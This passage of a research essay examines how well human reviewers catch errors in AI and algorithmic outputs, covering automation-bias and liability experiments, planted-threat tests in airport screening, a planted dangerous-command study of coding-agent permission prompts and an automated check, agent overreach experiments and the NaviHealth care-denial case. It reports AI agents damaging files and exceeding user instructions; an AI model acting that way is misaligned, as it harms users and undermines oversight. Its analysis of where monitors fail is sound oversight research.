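In signal detection theory, this kind of bias looks the same as fear. If Ruth's job makes every date look a little less suspicious to her, her threshold will seem to have risen, just as it would if she were afraid to speak. But a promise not to punish refusals would help only if she was afraid. One way to tell which it is would be to copy the experiment and ask reviewers for a confidential second opinion, with a reward for accuracy. If Ruth privately rejects dates that she officially approved, she is probably keeping quiet about her doubts. If she still approves them, she may believe they are right, and a reviewer with no stake in the answer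 should check them.

The Gujarat results are consistent with this research. Random assignment and central pay weakened the auditors' ties to the plants, which should reduce sincere bias as well as deliberate lying.

### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether people use automation better when they have to account for their performance. Volunteers did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had not reported, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Having to justify other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

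Accountability can make reviewers more careful, but it matters what they are accountable for. NaviHealth set case managers a target based on the algorithm's own number, which made them accountable for agreeing with it. Skitka's volunteers, by contrast, expected to account for their performance as a whole, even when they followed the aid. The experiment therefore does not remove the worry that reviewers will let bad outputs through if each override requires a report.

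The benefit is also less certain for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that holding airline pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may have made those pilots more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

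Pay can discourage checking even when nobody prefers a particular answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why with a simple model. Suppose a correct decision earns a reviewer *r*, a mistake costs her *m*, and working out the answer herself takes effort worth *e*. If the AI system is right with probability *a* and she would be right with probability *h*, she does better to accept its answer whenever

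*a* ≥ *h* − *e*/(*r* + *m*).

If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a mistake costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 2 pence to the reviewer, the last term is one-third. A reviewer who would be right 90% of the time should then accept answers from a system that is right only 57% of the time. Her choice is rational rather than careless, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort to her. A penalty for overriding the system, which the model leaves out, would make accepting even more attractive.

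Holstein and colleagues tested three ways of paying 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. Each scheme had a maximum total of £1.80. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if the correct answer was independent. The third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for correct independent answers only on images where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, while the bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue the money at the expense of good decisions.

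An employer who rewarded every refusal could expect similar problems. But the targeted bonus still gives reviewers no extra reason to check cases where the system is confident and wrong.

### Nurses and an improper order

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether nurses would refuse a doctor's unsafe order. A man calling himself a doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The nurses did not know him, hospital rules forbade such phone orders, and the label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug, which was actually a harmless sugar, and an observer stopped them.

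The researchers also described the situation to 12 other nurses, and 10 of them said they would not give the drug. Employers should therefore not rely much on surveys that ask reviewers whether they would refuse a dangerous output.

In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result. When they arranged for a doctor to order an overdose of Valium, 16 of 18 nurses refused. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, Rank and Jacobson believed the nurses could justify refusing because they knew the drug and what an overdose would do. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, emphasises that these nurses could discuss the order with others. The two studies differed in both respects, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered more.

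These experiments transfer less well to AI review than the factory audits do. An AI system has no standing to complain about Ruth, although her manager does. Hofling's nurses may also have assumed that the doctor knew something they didn't, and the experiment doesn't separate deference to his expertise from fear of his displeasure.

The Valium study suggests another way for the two kinds of dependence to reinforce each other. A nurse who knows what an overdose does can defend her refusal to a doctor. A reviewer with only a vague suspicion about an output has a weaker case to make to her manager, so losing skill may also make her less willing to refuse. If that is right, better information would improve both her judgement and her confidence in acting on it. Letting reviewers consult a colleague before they answer would also be easy to try.

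### Whom jurors blame

A reviewer may also worry about being sued. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in an invented case. An AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual dose of a cancer drug, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

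Among doctors who gave the same dose, those who disagreed with the AI scored 1.22 points lower than those who agreed with it. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when the AI had recommended the unusual dose. Doctors who gave the unusual dose scored 5.09 when the AI had recommended it and 3.87 when it had not.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and found a smaller penalty for disagreeing with the AI, 0.42 points for either dose. They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians marked a colleague down significantly for disagreeing with the AI only if he gave the unusual dose (by 0.76 points), while German laypeople did so only if he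 gave the standard dose (by 0.30 points).

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested the same issue with radiologists. More than 1,300 people each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| What the mock jurors learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
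|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who agreed with a mistaken AI were not significantly better protected from liability than those who used no AI, and those who disagreed with a correct AI fared considerably worse. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often think of AI as "magic", and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes errors.

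A rough calculation shows how this could affect a radiologist's decisions. Suppose she cares only about blame, and a lawsuit is equally likely after either mistake. In the brain bleed case, she would have a 50% chance of losing the suit if she had approved a wrong output and a 72.9% chance if she had refused a correct one. She should then refuse only if she thinks the AI is more than 59% likely to be wrong. If jurors treated the two mistakes alike, the threshold would be 50%.

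Telling jurors the error rates reduces both risks by about the same proportion, so refusal becomes no safer relative to approval and her threshold stays at 59%.

The order of work also seems to affect whether jurors find fault. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later mock trial in which nearly 300 jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. 75% found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not make physicians more accurate. Hospitals might still adopt this order because it looks better in court, and then mistake it for a safeguard.

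All of these jurors judged cases that had already ended in harm. A doctor who correctly overrides an AI system usually prevents the harm, so no case reaches a jury. The jurors also read short descriptions online, without the opposing experts and group deliberation of a real trial. The experiments do not show how much such verdicts influence doctors' decisions. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a British evaluation of software that prioritises chest X-rays, reports that some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They also had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked, and this may have made disagreement easier to defend.

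### The experiment that is missing

To measure how depending on an employer affects a person's review of AI systems, researchers would need to vary both whether the AI is wrong and what the reviewer loses by overriding it. A brief search found no such experiments from 2025 or 2026, although a few recent studies come close.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about obscure visual details in films. They could always decline to answer, and the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the last experiment, people declined 35% of the questions without advice and 1% when the advice appeared automatically.

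Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people who saw AI advice, these stakes raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 1% to 7%, and the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Participants without AI still did much better. Rewarding accuracy helped, but it did not make up for bad advice that people could not check. Nobody lost money simply for disagreeing with the AI, so the experiment does not show how such a penalty would affect people's answers.

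Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if it was attributed to an AI rather than a person. The experiment varied the error and its apparent source but not the penalty for correcting it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compare settings with higher and lower accountability, which also differs from a penalty for overriding.

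The missing experiment should use participants who are good at the task. A penalty for refusing approval can suppress a refusal only when the reviewer has noticed an error. The usual online volunteers would notice few errors, so testing them could make a very damaging penalty look almost harmless.

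## Approval records and tests with planted errors

Employers' records may supply some of what the experiments lack, because they cover skilled reviewers whose jobs are at stake. An approval log typically shows what the AI system proposed, what the reviewer decided and how long she took. But nobody can calculate a catch rate from a log without knowing which outputs were harmful.

### What approval logs leave open

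With *p* again standing for the harmful share of outputs, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false refusal rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer refuses is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A log shows what share of outputs a reviewer refused, but not what share were harmful, what share of the harmful ones she caught, or what share of the sound ones she refused. Suppose she refuses 3% of outputs, and 1% of outputs are harmful. She might catch every harmful output and refuse 2.0% of the sound ones, or catch none and refuse 3.0% of the sound ones. At best, a log sets an upper limit on the share of harmful outputs caught. If an auditor knew from another source that 10% of outputs were harmful, a reviewer who refused 3% of all outputs could be catching at most 30% of the harmful ones.

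Changes in approval rates over time are also hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, the company put the figure at 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of prompts may have changed. By August, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and prompts that never appear don't count towards the rate.

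Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and neither reason shows that experienced users would notice a dangerous command.

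Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, a contrast that is also hard to interpret. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the one-line commands that make up most approval prompts give them the least. Users may reject plans more often because they can see what they are rejecting. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and such rejections are weak evidence of whether they catch errors.

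People who carefully review one part of an AI system's work may not review the rest as carefully. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Despite the higher stakes, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

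Accident reports identify some harmful outputs, but only those that got through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Hardly anyone files a report when a reviewer stops a bad command, so these collections count misses but not catches. Logged refusals can't supply the missing count because they include refusals of harmless commands, and since a refused command never runs, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

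### Planted threats in airport security

A planted error solves this problem, because whoever planted it knows that the reviewer should refuse it. Many airports plant errors with a system called threat image projection. While a security screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to between 1% and 4% of the images. She presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately tells her whether it had added one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the added picture. If not, the bag goes for further inspection. Her catch rate, also called her hit rate, is the share of planted threats she detects.

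*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before returning to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results. A screener's standing therefore depends partly on finding threats, while Ruth puts her standing at risk when she refuses a date.

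In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared how well screeners detected planted threats and real ones. They used four years of data from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1.2 million planted threats, and the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's hit rate on planted threats went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, so the hit rate does measure something about how screeners handle real threats.

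Planted threats also make screeners look better than they are. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted threats. Some planted threats are too easy to spot. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 images from one airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for threats projected onto a bag.

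The average hit rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied also rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise images they had seen before, and the researchers could not separate the two effects using their data. An employer that reuses the same planted errors would have the same difficulty.

The airport's system also didn't record a false refusal rate. It recorded only the total number of bags that screeners stopped, and many of those contained too much liquid or had been packed wrongly. A screener worried about her hit rate could raise it just by stopping more bags. Calculating d′, which measures a reviewer's ability separately from her readiness to refuse, requires the false refusal rate as well.

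Planting threats affects screeners' performance as well as measuring it. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and real bombs are extremely rare, so projected ones help keep screeners alert. The hit rate therefore measures how well screeners do when they regularly see planted threats. If an insurer tested Ruth for a month and then stopped, it could not assume that she would keep catching as many errors. Buser and colleagues also want airports to keep their covert tests, partly because screeners who see threats only through the system may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the system didn't add a threat to it.

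### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic used a planted error to test how well people review a coding agent's commands, and published the results in August 2026 when it announced the switch to its automated check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

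The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, so readers can calculate the rest of the table by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
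| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the human and the automated check, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 6 more than the automated check alone (937) and 800 more than the human alone (143).

The testers also did worse on the commands that the automated check missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If their refusals had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

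Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who answered many prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue.

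Airport screening shows a decline too, though a much smaller one. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which screeners' hit rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. EU rules let screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Screeners expect planted threats and do nothing but search while at the machine, whereas a programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, each interrupting something she would rather be doing.

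### How much a yes is worth

These figures allow a rough estimate of how far a programmer's approval should reassure anyone. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by

share of dangerous commands approved / share of safe commands approved.

The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of all prompts and, assuming that dangerous commands are rare, about 97% of the safe ones. Dividing 0.864 by 0.97 gives 0.89, so the odds that an approved command is dangerous are only about 11% lower than before review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous before review, about 0.89 in 1,000 approved commands will be dangerous. With the 5% catch rate found late in long sessions, the odds are about 2% lower.

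A refusal changes the odds of danger more than an approval does. Reviewers refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of commands overall, so a refused command is about 4.5 times as likely to be dangerous as the average command. Even so, if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than five in 1,000 refused commands would be.

The 11% could be too high or too low because the two percentages behind it come from different groups. The 86.4% comes from paid testers in an artificial project, while the 97% comes from customers doing their own work. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they approved only 90% of safe commands, their approval would lower the odds that a command is dangerous by 4%. If customers caught 40% of dangerous commands, their approval would lower those odds by 38%.

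Customers might do better than the testers, who had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the code they were working on, because it wasn't theirs. The testers also knew less about what the agent was supposed to be doing. In most of the automated check's misses that Anthropic examined for its March post, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A programmer who reads the prompt knows best what she authorised, so the 6 extra catches may understate what an attentive owner of the code would add.

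The March post describes the check as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where mistakes have serious consequences. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% does not contradict the 11% it missed in the August study. Anthropic has changed the check since March, and the catch rate also depends partly on the choice of errors, which was very different in the two tests.

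Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept that the agent can work with fewer interruptions. It says business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, readily agreed on his blog that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. But he noted that the check missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the company's further claims about resisting deliberate attacks.

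No tester's job was at stake, either. As far as anyone knows, testers could refuse commands without penalty, yet they approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The study therefore shows how little a prompt may achieve even when refusing is safe, but it can't show how much worse programmers would do with a manager pressing them to deliver.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These sessions were real work, but users chose which kind of review to have. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking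 each step himself when he works on live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more chances for serious harm, however well people reviewed them.

### When reviewers see more and errors are common

Two smaller studies, neither run by a company selling the agent, found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full invoices.

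The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first, the conventional kind, gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The table shows the results as catch rates and uses the same formula as before to calculate how much a yes lowered the odds of a violation.

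| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Fall in odds after a yes | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 40% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 52% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 63% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked steps and combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 72% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it better may also have helped, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last prompt than with the one before it, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. False refusals increased as the prompts became fuller, so reporting only the catch rates would have exaggerated the gain. Reviewers with linked evidence were faster than those with the plain log and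 caught at least as many violations in the sample.

Even with the short description, the volunteers caught more than three times the share of violations that Anthropic's testers did. The violations were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the test conditions probably explain much of the gap. Half of the requests were violations, and a programmer who met them that often would soon start reading the prompts. The volunteers also had nothing to do but review, and they finished after 12 decisions.

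Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated check, and others set rules in advance that could allow a type of action, forbid it or make the agent ask each time. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who set rules than among those who decided on each action, and 14.5 points lower than with the automated check.

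By these estimates, human approval did slightly better than automation, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The actions involved things ordinary people understand, such as spending money or sending a message, and more than a third of them were excessive. The conditions in Anthropic's study are closer to those of a long working day, so its catch rate is probably the better guide for routine use of coding agents. But it doesn't show that people are generally worse than machines at reviewing actions.

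The rules failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most of the excessive actions back to them for a decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant had approved them. Participants did not refuse more of the excessive actions when they saw fewer prompts.

### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

A similar test happened by accident, with people doing their real jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. The tool labeled cases "mandatory" when they had the highest predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases.

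A software fault then fed wrong data into the tool, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. In effect, the fault planted errors that the researchers could later check against what the tool would have shown if it had worked properly.

The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, with more than half of the underestimated cases leading to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the tool displayed.

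Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled "mandatory", and 57% of those it had labelled wrongly. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, compared with the testers' 13.6%, but they also overrode many correct ones. According to the study, they investigated about 71% of the cases that deserved the label, so a decision to investigate lowered the odds that the label was wrong by only about 20%. By the same method, a decision not to investigate a case with a score between 11 and 15 lowered the odds that the score was too low by about 40%.

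These workers had several advantages that the coding testers lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important was that they could still hear the original allegation and search the county's records themselves. When the fault replaced part of a family's history with zeros, the worker could still find the correct history in those records. The workers also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. In other words, they had little system dependence. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, and they ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

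Making the decision was also the purpose of the workers' job, so it did not interrupt their work. The county did not expect them to follow every score, since the score measured only one of the things they had to consider. Disagreement was therefore normal, and a worker could override a score without claiming that the tool had malfunctioned.

The workers' dependence on their employer may help explain why they handled low scores better than high ones. They could investigate a low-scoring case on their own authority, but had to persuade a supervisor before dropping a "mandatory" one. This fits the idea that people refuse less often when refusing is harder. But workers may also have investigated doubtful cases because missing a child in danger seemed worse than troubling a family unnecessarily. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it did not measure whether anyone suffered for overriding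 a score. The county was open about the fault, which suggests it was fairly willing to hear that its tool was wrong.

### How many errors to plant

An employer that plants only a few errors learns little about how many its reviewers miss. Suppose an insurer plants 30 wrong dates and its reviewers refuse 27. The measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. If they refused 270 out of 300, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%. Even a perfect score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 89%.

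Judging individual reviewers takes longer still. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' hit rates that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. They needed roughly 100 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, which took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener, depending on the half-year, because screeners become harder to tell apart as most of them approach a perfect score.

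If Ruth decided on 40 dates a week and 2% of them were planted, she would see 30 planted errors in about nine months and 200 in nearly five years. Her insurer could not rate her fairly on so few. It could pool the results of all its reviewers, much as Anthropic did by showing one dangerous command to each of 1,053 people. This gives a good estimate for the approval step as a whole, but not for any one person. An average catch rate of 50% could come from a group in which half the reviewers catch every planted error and the rest catch none.

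The studies suggest several other precautions for anyone planning such a test:

- An approved planted error must never take effect. With patients, this means using closed cases or intercepting the decision before it reaches anyone.
- The errors should resemble ones the system really makes, including some that are hard to notice, because easy ones inflate the catch rate.
- The test should include outputs that somebody has established are sound, so that it also gives a false refusal rate.
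- Reviewers should meet the errors during ordinary work, with their usual caseload and targets, and late in a session as well as early.
- Somebody who gains nothing from a high catch rate should choose the errors, for the same reason that plants in Gujarat should not choose their own auditors.

The usual targets need to stay in place during the test, because without them it would measure only whether Ruth can recognise a bad date, not whether she dares to refuse it. But telling reviewers about the planted errors eases the pressure on them to approve. If any bad date might be a test, Ruth has a good excuse for refusing it, and her manager has less reason to complain. That could be an easy way to make refusal safer, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while the tests continue.

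Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can plant a known error. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured deference in such cases in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 experienced analysts to study data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of several points where two choices were defensible, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. On the analytical decisions, they made the agent's choice 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the expected rate would be 50%.

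This shows how much of the decision was the analysts' own. It is not a catch rate, because following defensible advice was not a mistake. An insurer could run a similar test on closed cases by showing different reviewers the same patient with predicted dates a few days apart. If the reviewers' answers differed by almost as much as the predicted dates, their approval would mostly repeat the prediction.

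Asking the reviewers would be easier but probably less informative. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

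## Workplace cases in which disagreement was costly

Employers rarely test reviewers with planted errors and publish the results, and an employer that punishes refusals has little reason to do so. Most of the evidence about such workplaces comes from journalists, lawsuits and official inquiries. NaviHealth is one of the best-documented cases involving an algorithm, although the company disputes much of what its former employees say. Some claims rest on internal documents, some on people's memories, and some so far only on lawyers' allegations.

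### What NaviHealth's documents contain

nH Predict does more than estimate a length of stay. According to Ross and Herman, its six-page report also assesses the patient's mobility and mental abilities, and forecasts their medical needs and a target discharge date. These estimates come from what happened to similar patients, which makes them a doubtful guide to what a patient needs. Some of those earlier patients went home because they had family to look after them, and others because they could no longer pay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". A tool could forecast stays perfectly and still give new patients too little care because earlier ones got too little.

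The evidence for the 3% target in 2022 and the 1% target in 2023 is strong because STAT obtained the documents. They include one case manager's goals for each year and a presentation to a larger group of employees that showed their monthly results against the 1% target. The employees met the target early in the year and began to miss it in the summer.

The target may have tightened less than these figures suggest. The 2023 goal counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If the earlier target left them out, the new one gave case managers some extra days.

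Under a training document, case managers were to answer a nurse who argued that a patient was not safe to leave by saying that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The reply still put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed with the prediction, and the nurse had no way to inspect the data behind it.

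STAT also reviewed internal messages from 2021 in which employees complained that physicians had ended coverage for patients the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told employees that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said the company had not known about the complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case. If the messages are accurate, the patients lost their coverage even though these employees had recognised the problem and spoken up.

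### What former employees add

STAT relied on former employees to learn what happened to people who missed the target, which the documents do not show. Most stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The former employees said that managers pushed back when someone tried to extend a stay and asked whether people who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

NaviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who let STAT use her name, in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed deadlines for filing paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, so even by her own account she was not fired purely for disagreeing with the algorithm. A heavy caseload can give an employer a second, less controversial reason to fire someone who misses a target.

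Lynch's supervisor also told her, "Your appeals are high." Patients can appeal to an outside contractor when NaviHealth ends their coverage, and an employer could count successful appeals to measure how often its end dates were wrong. But Lynch thought her managers wanted her to explain the decisions better so that fewer patients would appeal. The company says it asks patients why they appealed to help solve their problems. Families were also angry at Lynch for denials that physicians had issued.

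Another former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that NaviHealth could review the case again. She said a new denial nearly always followed. Gloria Bent told a Senate subcommittee under oath that she overturned two denials of care for her husband, a brain surgery patient, in 2022. A third denial came a few days later, and she lost that appeal. He went home with a fever, then spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth would not discuss his care without a privacy waiver, and told STAT that repeated denials can have several causes, such as a patient's home becoming ready for their return.

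Bent's account does not show that the algorithm caused the third denial or that a longer stay would have prevented the infection. But if the former case manager is right about the new reviews, even a refusal from an independent body might protect a patient for only a few days.

### The company's sworn account

UnitedHealth gave a detailed answer in February 2026, after patients suing it asked a court to make it hand over more records. The company filed sworn declarations from several managers with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Allysia Druga, NaviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, said that care coordinators (the case managers in STAT's reporting) may approve more days but may not deny them. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to a physician.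 NaviHealth has about 122 physicians in this role, and only they can end coverage.

Former employees describe a different process, in which coordinators had to ask physicians to extend stays and, they say, were turned down most of the time. It is unclear why coordinators needed to ask if they could extend stays themselves. Perhaps they formally had the authority but rarely dared to use it. Druga was mostly describing how the company works now, so the rules may also have changed.

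Druga said that nH Predict helps families and nursing homes plan a patient's discharge. It also helps set the dates on which coordinators review a stay, which they can change using their own judgement. So even in the company's account, the prediction influences when somebody asks whether payment should stop.

The company's lawyers made a stronger claim than Druga did, writing that physicians had never relied on nH Predict to refuse a request for nursing home admission. Druga said that NaviHealth does not use the tool to deny care, but also that from 2019 until May 2023 its process was to run an nH Predict report when referring an admission request to a physician. The lawyers' claim could still be true, since a physician could have received the report and ignored it.

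At least one NaviHealth physician cited a prediction when deciding whether a patient should stay. Two days before Frances Walter's insurer issued its denial in 2019, a medical director mentioned the 16.6-day estimate while arguing that she had recovered enough to leave, according to records STAT obtained. UnitedHealth did not own NaviHealth at the time and was not Walter's insurer. The physician might have reached the same view without the estimate.

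UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators do not deny care. It offered documents to show that physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. That would rule out one kind of pressure on physicians, but a coordinator could still be afraid to approve more days.

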